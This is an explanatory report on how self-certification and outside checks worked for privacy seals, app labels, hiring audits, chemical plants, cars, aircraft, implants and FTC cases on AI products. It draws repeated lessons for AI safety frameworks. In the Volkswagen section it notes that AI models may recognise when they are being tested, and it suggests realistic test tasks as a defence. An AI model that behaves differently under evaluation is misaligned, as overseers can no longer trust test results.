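European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by joining Safe Harbor, a scheme agreed between the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce. A company declared that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department added the company to a public list.

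In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the Australian consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) checked all 1,597 entries on that list. After he removed duplicates, companies that handled no European data, and those whose membership had lapsed, 1,109 remained. Only 348 passed his basic tests, which mainly checked whether a company had an accessible privacy policy and told customers where to take a dispute. He tested just one of the seven principles and didn't examine how any company handled data.

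The figure of 348 depends on judgments that a company could dispute. Connolly removed 107 companies because their chosen arbitrator was too expensive for ordinary people. One arbitration service charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum. He removed another 151 because they hadn't put their privacy policy on a public website. A company that had joined just to transfer its own employees' records might reasonably have given the policy only to those employees.

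His count of false membership claims involves much less judgment. On their websites, 206 organisations claimed to be current Safe Harbor members when they weren't. Many had joined and let their membership lapse, in one case as early as June 2003. Private trustmark schemes, such as TRUSTe's, were vouching for the membership of 36 of the 206. The schemes could have found these errors by checking the public list.

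Some companies claimed official approval they didn't have, much as AI vendors do when they call themselves "NIST certified". Connolly found 24 companies that claimed certification by the Department of Commerce or the EU, neither of which certified anyone. The department made such claims more likely by issuing a "Safe Harbor Certification Mark". Companies were supposed to put the words "we self-certify compliance with" in front of the mark, but the words weren't part of it, and at least one company left them out.

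Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told a committee of the European Parliament that the number of false claims had risen to 427 by September 2013. The scheme had grown too, so about one claim in seven was false, much the same share as in 2008. A European Commission report put the share at about 10%, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Other practices had improved, and more than 90% of members now had a public privacy policy. Publishing a policy is easy and customers notice if it is missing, but few would check a membership list.

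Companies risked little by making a false claim. The FTC took action against six small companies in 2009 but, according to Connolly, imposed no real sanctions. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2014) reported that twelve more companies settled similar charges in early 2014.

The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of American surveillance. The court also held that a self-certification scheme can be acceptable, but that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2020. Companies still certify themselves under the current Data Privacy Framework, which dates from 2023. The Department of Commerce now reviews each application before listing the company, forbids companies to claim membership before they are listed, and looks for false claims by companies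 that have left. Customers can also take complaints to an independent body for free. These changes address most of the faults Connolly counted, but a company can still choose to verify its own compliance with the principles.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels for apps in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The label shows which kinds of data an app collects and why. The app's developer fills it in, and Apple has stated that it doesn't verify the information.

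In *See No Evil*, Mozilla researchers Stopper and Caltrider (2023) compared Google's labels with the privacy policies of 40 very popular apps. They graded 16 apps as poor, 15 as needing improvement and 6 as OK. They couldn't grade the other 3 because a label or the relevant part of a policy was missing. TikTok, for example, declared on its label that it shared no data with third parties, but its privacy policy listed third parties it shared data with.

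Google told The Record, a news site, that the grades were arbitrary and that Mozilla had confused company-wide policies with labels for a single app. This objection is fair for Minecraft, which linked only to the general policy of its owner, Microsoft, but less convincing for TikTok. Google's rules may explain other mismatches, because developers don't have to declare data that they share with "service providers". A label can follow these rules and still leave out something users would want to know. Mozilla asked Google how many apps it had acted against over inaccurate labels in the past year, and Google gave no number.

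Studies of many more apps have found similar results. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) used a language model to analyze the privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps. The labels and policies disagreed on about a third of the disclosures, mostly because the label omitted something that the policy disclosed. More than 90% of apps had at least one mismatch, but this figure is weaker evidence because each app allows up to 28 comparisons (14 kinds of data, each checked for collection and sharing). If the language model got 5% of comparisons wrong at random, about three-quarters of apps would show a mismatch even if every label were perfect. That error rate can't explain disagreement on a third of all disclosures.

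Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty is the Best Policy*, also found discrepancies when they compared privacy labels with privacy policies for 474,669 apps in Apple's store. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available in both Apple's and Google's stores, which found that 60% declared different practices on the two labels. Apple and Google define some terms differently, so not every difference is an error.

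All these studies compare one declaration with another, and both can be wrong. Finding out what an app does requires running it and monitoring the data it sends, as Koch (2022) did in a peer-reviewed study of 1,687 apps from Apple's German store. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their label didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers opened each app but didn't interact with it, and many apps collect more data once somebody starts using them.

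*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) went further by having software tap through the apps. Of the 5,102 apps fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match what the app did. That share doesn't apply to the App Store as a whole, because the researchers had picked apps that used sensitive data or whose labels already looked inconsistent. In a sample checked by hand, about 11% of the violations the software reported were false alarms, and it missed about 40% of the real ones.

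In 3,281 of these apps, the label left out data that the app was sending. For 2,346 of them, the privacy policy left out the same data, so a reviewer who used Mozilla's method would have found no fault. The same could happen to someone who compares an AI company's safety framework with its system card, since the company writes both.

Many of the developers probably didn't know that their labels were wrong. Apps often contain ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies, and the developer has to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 of these companies' guides to filling in the label and found that 14 were incomplete, incorrect or vague. One analytics company's code collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide omitted location from the data to declare. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model may similarly repeat the supplier's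 safety claims in good faith, with no way to check them.

### New York's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the software.

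The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. They found no audit for 95% of the employers, but not all of those employers had necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to disclose it. An applicant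 who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published audits probably aren't typical either. An employer whose software treats groups very differently has a strong reason to conclude that its recruiters still make the real decisions, because a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue. If many employers reason this way, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. At TRUSTe, by contrast, the least trustworthy websites had the most to gain from taking part.

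In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law on hiring software. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also received only two complaints in two years, and when the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring software were misrouted. Employers that aren't investigated don't pay the fines the law allows, which are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

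### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

If companies with a label do worse than others, either worse companies sought the label (a selection effect) or the label changed how they behaved (a treatment effect). The difference doesn't matter to a buyer deciding which website to trust, but it matters to a government deciding whether to promote a label, because a label that only attracts good companies makes nobody safer, even if buyers find it useful.

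Researchers have tried to separate the two effects for Responsible Care, a program the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other risks. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks or expel companies that fell short.

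King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using the emissions that American plants must report to the government each year. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, which is a selection effect. Over time, members improved more slowly than non-members, which suggests that membership at least didn't help. However, plants estimate and report their own emissions, so members could look worse if the programme made them count more carefully.

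A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. The good reputation that came with membership may have relieved some of the pressure to clean up. But when the same researchers studied accidents, they estimated that membership cut them by about two-thirds.

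Both estimates depend on assumptions about why companies joined, which nobody can fully test. If they are right, the same unchecked programme worked on plant accidents but failed on pollution. A likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. AI developers may likewise take more care to prevent the theft of model weights, which would cost them a lot, than to prevent harm to strangers.

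In 2002 the association changed the programme to require members to have a management system certified by outside auditors. The 2013 estimates cover the years before this change, so they don't show whether the certification helped.

Better evidence for outside certification comes from ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Toffel studied thousands of American factories in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006). Factories that adopted the standard already had better environmental records than others. To test whether the standard itself helped, he matched each adopter with similar factories that hadn't adopted it, and the adopters went on to improve more. Matching can't rule out hidden differences, such as a new manager who brought in both the standard and cleaner machinery. But the certificate was still a useful guide for a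 buyer who only wanted a cleaner supplier.

### What set the better labels apart

| Scheme | Who decided whether a company qualified | What a company risked if it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe, mainly from the applicant's own answers | Loss of the seal, which had happened twice in ten years |
| BBBOnLine | The Better Business Bureau, after a detailed evaluation | Rejection, or a long wait |
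| Safe Harbor | The company | A settlement with the FTC, in a handful of cases |
| App privacy labels | The developer | Usually a request to correct the label |
| Local Law 144 | The employer decided whether it needed an audit | A fine, if the city noticed |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The company | Very little |
| ISO 14001 | An outside certifier, who came back regularly | Loss of the certificate |

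Price doesn't explain which labels worked. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine charged similar top fees, $7,999 and $7,000 a year. A dishonest site can pay a fee as easily as an honest one, but it would have much more trouble passing a close examination. A high price for an AI badge is therefore a poor sign of quality unless it covers such an examination.

Formal penalties also don't explain which labels tracked better performance. Local Law 144 provides for daily fines and ISO 14001 for none, yet a company that fell short of ISO 14001 was probably more likely to be told so, because a certifier visited. The two labels that tracked better performance, BBBOnLine weakly and ISO 14001 more clearly, both had someone outside the company look at its practices before granting the label. Seven schemes are too few to prove that this outside review was the reason, especially since they cover different risks.

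ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, follows the same model as ISO 14001, so its certificates might also identify better companies. Toffel could test this for factories because American law requires them to report their emissions every year, certified or not. AI companies publish no comparable figures on the harm their systems cause, so researchers can't yet compare certified companies with the rest.

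## Case histories of self-certification in cars, aircraft and medical devices

American carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no outside examination like those BBBOnLine and ISO 14001 required. The system has lasted for almost sixty years.

The car industry illustrates how self-certification can work, but checks on manufacturers failed in the cases of the Boeing 737 MAX, Volkswagen's diesels and a French breast implant. We can't tell from these cases how often such checks fail, because investigators report on disasters at length and hardly anyone studies certificates that proved correct.

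### How American carmakers certify their own cars

In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new model. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes, seat belts and tyres, but the manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself, as NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains. The law requires the manufacturer to use "reasonable care", and the manufacturer attaches a label stating that the vehicle conforms to the federal standards.

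NHTSA, not the manufacturer, writes those standards, and the law requires it to state them in objective terms. In one brake test, for example, a passenger car has to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres. A carmaker and its critics may disagree about whether a car passed, but not about what counts as a pass. Few AI safety frameworks contain a rule this clear.

NHTSA has tested vehicles since 1968 to check manufacturers' declarations. Its compliance office selects vehicles at random each year, buys them from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. Manufacturers therefore can't send in specially prepared cars. The test procedures are public, so manufacturers can run the same tests first, and NHTSA advises them to test more strictly to leave a margin.

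If a car fails a test, the manufacturer can check the instruments' calibration, examine the car and question the laboratory's staff. If the evidence still points to a violation and the manufacturer won't recall the car, the case can go to NHTSA's lawyers, then to a public hearing and a final decision by the head of the agency.

Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect. They must then notify the owners and fix the fault, usually for free. Larger manufacturers send NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. If hundreds of owners make warranty claims for the same part, NHTSA may spot a defect that the manufacturer hasn't acknowledged, and it can order a recall.

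The reporting duty covers much more than the certificate does. In 2025, manufacturers recalled 29.3 million vehicles in 891 recalls, according to NHTSA (2026). Only 242 were for breaking a standard. The other 649 were for safety defects that a truthful certificate wouldn't have ruled out.

NHTSA's figures also suggest that pressure from a regulator matters. The agency lists 13% of vehicle recalls between 2005 and 2025 as "influenced", apparently meaning that its enquiries helped prompt them. These recalls covered 39% of all recalled vehicles. Manufacturers may be slowest to act when a recall is large and expensive, but NHTSA may also choose to investigate the most widespread defects.

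The system has weaknesses. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that NHTSA's compliance office had no documented procedures or training for reviewing the laboratories' test reports. The OIG later audited a sample of NHTSA's investigations from 2018 to 2021, and Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reports that the agency had missed its deadlines or failed to follow its procedures more than 90% of the time. Recalls also leave some vehicles unrepaired, with an average repair rate of 73.4% for recalls from 2024.

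The road fatality rate dropped by 80% over six decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020). Seat-belt laws, safer roads and better emergency medicine all helped, so it would be wrong to credit the drop to self-certification. The long life of the American system also doesn't show that it works better than approval before sale.

A carmaker's declaration is credible because a false one is risky. NHTSA may buy the car and test it, owners complain when parts fail, and a recall can cost far more than fixing the original fault would have. The label itself adds very little protection for drivers, and without the testing and recalls it would be about as credible as a badge on an AI company's website.

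### Voluntary reports on automated driving

NHTSA's approach to automated driving was much closer to an AI safety framework. In September 2017 it published voluntary guidance covering 12 safety areas, including cybersecurity and crash protection. To support public trust, it encouraged developers to publish a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment" explaining how they dealt with each area.

Developers could use their own methods and didn't have to publish anything. According to the guidance, quoted in Land Line's *Highway agency revamps self-driving car guidelines*, companies need not delay testing and the assessments "are not subject to federal approval". There was a good argument for this flexibility, since nobody yet knew how to test a driverless car properly and a detailed rule might have locked in a bad method.

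Six months later, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The automated driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone.

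The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with the complacency that sets in when a machine does most of the driving. Uber hadn't published a self-assessment when the crash happened, and NHTSA's guidance didn't require one. The company published its first self-assessment eight months later. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that Uber later promised to disclose more.

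By November 2019 only 16 companies had filed self-assessments, while 62 had permits to test in California, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). An NTSB investigator named Becic, quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, called some of the assessments "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures". He pointed out that the guidance had no metrics. Without them, a reader would have no basis for saying that a company had failed any of the 12 areas, even if it had written only a few paragraphs on each.

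The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory before testing on public roads and evaluate whether the safeguards they describe are appropriate. The evaluation matters more, because an honest report from Uber, disclosing that the car wouldn't brake in an emergency, would have helped only if somebody had then asked how Uber kept its operators awake and watching the road.

The reports are still voluntary. NHTSA's 2025 filing to renew the scheme, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (which shares its title with the original guidance), cut the expected number of responses from 20 to 4 and estimated that each would take 600 hours, far longer than Ethicality's ten-minute application. NHTSA now lists 26 companies on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, including Apple, which gave up on building a car in 2024, and warns that being listed doesn't mean federal approval.

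The NTSB says in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that the reports have "a very limited benefit" and that no federal rules require companies to manage safety risks when they test automated vehicles on public roads. Some states have their own requirements. The board marks several other recommendations from its investigations as closed, but not the two about self-assessments.

Developers of automated vehicles have some binding duties. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered them to report certain crashes. Ordinary defect law also applies to their software, and NHTSA lists recalls of automated driving systems by Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox between 2022 and 2025. Waymo, Zoox and Pony.ai also appear on the list of voluntary self-assessments, but a passenger would learn more about what has gone wrong with the companies' cars from the recall notices.

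### Boeing and the missing information about MCAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, so the Boeing 737 MAX went through a stricter process than any American car. But Good Morning America explains that the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress mandated. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any government inspector could, but they also depend on the company for their jobs.

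The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, new to the 737, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators for the House transportation committee concluded that the FAA hadn't received information it needed. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who did delegated work for the FAA, raised concerns inside the company, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing didn't change the design enough to deal with the problem.

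Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical. According to the committee's preliminary findings, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing did this to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training, and MCAS received less attention as a new system as a result. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) quotes the final report's finding that Boeing concealed "the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. Pilots who didn't know about MCAS were badly placed to diagnose it in the seconds they had.

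The FAA could refuse to certify the aircraft, but its approval was less independent than it looked because the agency relied on Boeing to identify which parts needed close review.

Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, notes that the committee blamed several failures, including Boeing's engineering and the FAA's own oversight. The committee's Democratic majority prepared the report. The FAA defended its record in a statement quoted by AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, saying that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs". The MAX case shows that a regulator needs a way to hear concerns directly from the manufacturer's staff who do certification work. It doesn't prove that they should never do that work, since delegation had gone on for decades without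 disasters like these.

The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". The original rules had allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor for MCAS, and even an honest declaration that the aircraft met those rules wouldn't have made it safe. The FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the MAX could fly passengers again.

### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

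American paperwork requirements are stricter for car emissions than for car safety. A manufacturer tests its vehicles and certifies the results, but it can't sell them without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as EHS Today's *EPA: Volkswagen Deliberately Tried to Evade Clean Air Standards* explains. Volkswagen's diesels received these certificates because they passed the laboratory tests.

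Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because the company had installed software that detected when a test was under way. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car in a laboratory runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched that pattern, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

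The researchers who found the discrepancy weren't looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, and it expected American models to prove it. It hired a team at West Virginia University. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, they tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads.

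The EPA had been spot-checking a few dozen vehicles a year and hadn't found a problem. Testing more cars the same way wouldn't have helped, because Volkswagen's software was built to recognise the test. The researchers in West Virginia succeeded because they measured the cars under conditions that Volkswagen's engineers hadn't prepared for. AI models may also recognise a test, so a sensible check would include some tasks that look like ordinary use.

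The university researchers' measurements weren't enough to make Volkswagen admit to the software. They submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to the software only on 3 September 2015, after the EPA and its Californian counterpart had made clear that they wouldn't certify the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen couldn't sell the new cars without that certification, which only regulators could withhold.

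### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants, which European law treats as high-risk medical devices. A notified body must assess such devices before the manufacturer can sell them. PIP chose the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which audited its quality system. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts that in 2010 PIP was found to have been filling implants with industrial instead of medical-grade silicone.

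PIP could satisfy an auditor of its quality system with documents describing the approved silicone, as long as nobody compared the documents with what was in the implants. TÜV Rheinland also announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide anything it didn't want the auditors to see.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, couldn't recover damages from PIP because it was insolvent. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland instead, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

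In response to a German court, the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. But if the body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations.

A notified body had to act on evidence of a problem, but it didn't have to look where it was most likely to find any. The law, read carefully, could therefore leave patients with little protection from a manufacturer that lied consistently.

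Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, point out that the court confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect a device's end users. The court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages directly from the notified body, so a patient could not be sure that the issuer of a certificate would pay if it was wrong.

Soon after the judgment, in April 2017, the EU adopted a new regulation that requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples. It has applied to medical devices since May 2021. An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the old system, so the certificate gives little protection against a company that keeps tidy but inaccurate records.

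### Measurement, reporting and the power to stop sales

The American car system combines independent measurement, a duty to report faults and a power to stop sales. The other cases show what can happen when one of these is missing or doesn't work:

| Case | Independent measurement | Duty to report faults | Power to stop sales or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | NHTSA buys cars and has them tested | Within five working days | NHTSA can order a recall |
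| Automated-driving self-assessments | None under the scheme | None under the scheme | None under the scheme, though recall law still applies |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA relied partly on Boeing's staff | A concern about MCAS didn't reach the FAA | The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash |
| Volkswagen diesels | Predictable laboratory tests, until outsiders tested the cars on the road | Volkswagen hid the software | Regulators threatened to withhold certificates |
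| PIP implants | The auditor didn't test the implants | PIP hid the silicone | French authorities took the implants off the market |

Effective oversight needs both good information and the power to act on it. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but it acted too late because it didn't yet understand how dangerous MCAS was. Volkswagen could easily ignore the university team's measurements because the team had no authority over the company, and it kept selling its diesels for more than a year after the team reported them.

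A duty to report is the easiest of the three to write into a framework and the easiest to break. Companies are most tempted to keep quiet about the faults that would cost them most, as Volkswagen and PIP did. The duty still helps, because honest employees know what they are supposed to do and a regulator can punish the silence as well as the fault. But it works much better if the company knows that somebody else may find the fault first. Companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, faced no such threat in its early years.

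The team in West Virginia needed only a few cars, some portable equipment and a road. Anyone with an account can similarly test a public chatbot, but an outsider checking how a company guards its model weights needs the company's permission or a legal right to enter.

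## What regulators and courts require of a safety claim

A regulator can subpoena a company's internal test results and compare them with what the company told its customers. In the United States, most such cases rely on consumer protection law that is decades older than the AI industry. California has also passed a law specifically for AI safety frameworks, and New York and the European Union have their own rules.

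### How US law judges a claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the states have similar laws. The FTC explained how it applies the ban in two policy statements from the early 1980s. Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot to schools with the line "Independently tested. Blocks 99% of harmful requests."

The FTC first considers the overall impression a claim gives a reasonable customer, so a literally true sentence can still deceive. "Independently tested" suggests that a chatbot did well, and a company whose chatbot did badly can't defend itself by pointing out that a test took place. If reasonable readers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, such as head teachers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would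 read it. Business customers count as consumers too.

Praise such as "world-class" or "the best in town" is known in law as puffery, meaning it is too vague to sue over. Nobody can measure such a claim, so courts assume that reasonable buyers don't rely on it. Much of the language in corporate policies falls into this category. When shareholders sued the insurer Cigna over statements about integrity and compliance in its code of ethics, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the statements were "a textbook example" of puffery. That was a securities case, but the same reasoning applies to safety claims. A court would probably treat "We take safety seriously" as puffery, but not "blocks 99% of harmful requests", which can be measured.

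The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, so it would hardly need to argue materiality in our example. It doesn't have to prove that any particular school relied on the claim, or that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The last step is substantiation, which requires an advertiser to have evidence that gives it a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. The rule comes from a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy sold by Pfizer. How much evidence is needed depends on the product, the cost of getting the evidence, what experts in the field would expect, and the harm if the claim is wrong. If the advertisement mentions a level of proof, such as "tests show", the company must have at least that proof.

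The timing of tests matters a good deal for AI safety claims. A company that publishes a 99% figure before running its first proper test has broken the rule that evidence must come before the claim, even if the test later gives 99%. If a company tests one version of its chatbot and then sells another, the test might no longer support the claim.

The same steps apply to the sentence "Our models are governed by the X Framework". A reasonable customer would take it to mean that the company follows the framework, so the company should have records showing that it does before publishing the sentence. The FTC has treated promises in privacy policies as enforceable claims since the late 1990s, and its case against TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, concerned a procedural promise to carry out yearly re-checks.

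### Four AI claims and the evidence behind them

Regulators have applied these rules to several AI companies. Four cases show what they compare:

| Company and product | Claim | What the regulator alleged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons, and flagged laptops and water bottles | Settlement with the FTC, November 2024 |
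| IntelliVision, face recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates that varied with sex and region of birth | Settlement with the FTC, final in January 2025 |
| Workado, AI-text detector | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | Settlement with the FTC, final in August 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patients' records | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | Figures that were probably inaccurate | Settlement with Texas, September 2024 |

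All four companies settled, so no court tested the evidence. Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more than the settlement, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

Evolv had scanners in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, one of them failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student then used it to stab another. Staff turned up the scanner's sensitivity, and half of its alarms were then false. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv had in effect claimed both that its scanner caught weapons and that it let harmless objects through. A scanner can do well on either one with the right setting, so customers needed to know how well it did on both at the same setting. Similarly, a developer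 who reports that its model refuses dangerous requests should report how many harmless ones it refuses.

IntelliVision's claim was ambiguous because research on face recognition defines "bias" in several ways, and a system can be unbiased under one definition and biased under another. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a separate statement that IntelliVision needed to say so if it had a particular definition in mind and that, because it hadn't, it had to be able to substantiate every reasonable reading of its claim. A company that calls its model "safe" or "aligned" without defining the word runs the same risk, provided the word is specific enough in context to count as a factual claim. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, although it had advertised millions of faces.

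Workado sold its detector to check whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The FTC alleged that the model had been built to classify academic writing, while Workado advertised the tool for blog posts and other general text. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, guessing would be right half the time, so 53% accuracy is close to useless. The 98% figure might have been accurate for the kind of text the model was trained on. AI safety tests can mislead in the same way if a company tests a model only in English and then claims that it is safe in every language it supports.

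In the Texas case, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, where a hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work by people who can read a medical record. Pieces maintained that its figure was accurate. The rate also depends heavily on which errors count as severe. Texas required Pieces to disclose its definitions and method if it advertised such figures, or to have an independent auditor assess them.

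None of the four companies paid a fine, partly because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim. Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation. A dishonest seller might therefore treat the first case as a free warning, although lost customers and legal fees can cost far more than a fine would have.

### California makes the framework a duty

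Consumer law applies to companies that make claims, so a developer could avoid most of the legal risk by publishing nothing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) ended that option for the largest developers in January 2026. FPF's *California's SB 53* lists the law's main parts as published frameworks, transparency reports on models, reporting of serious safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

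Companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework. It must describe how the company handles topics including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

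SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the company follows its framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 18 hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a legislative committee, amendments exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

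The statute requires a company to keep its promises but lets it decide how much to promise. Compare two companies that both test their safeguards in ten months of the year and skip the other two:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework promises | "We test our safeguards every month" | "We test our safeguards regularly" |
| What the company does | Ten tests in a year | Ten tests in a year |
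| Breaches of its framework | Two | Probably none |
| Maximum penalty for the missed tests | $2 million | Probably nothing |
| Can it say "we follow our framework"? | No | Probably yes |

The two companies are equally safe, but only Company A is exposed to penalties. Company B can advertise its perfect record. A lawyer who read this table would advise Company A to change "every month" to "regularly" in the next version.

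The incentive is limited because Company A would have to publish that change and give a reason for it, and critics would notice. The attorney general could also argue that "regularly" doesn't describe how the company handles the topic, as the statute requires. No court has yet decided how much detail is enough. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the choices that will shape the law's effects (Ziosi 2026, in *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace).

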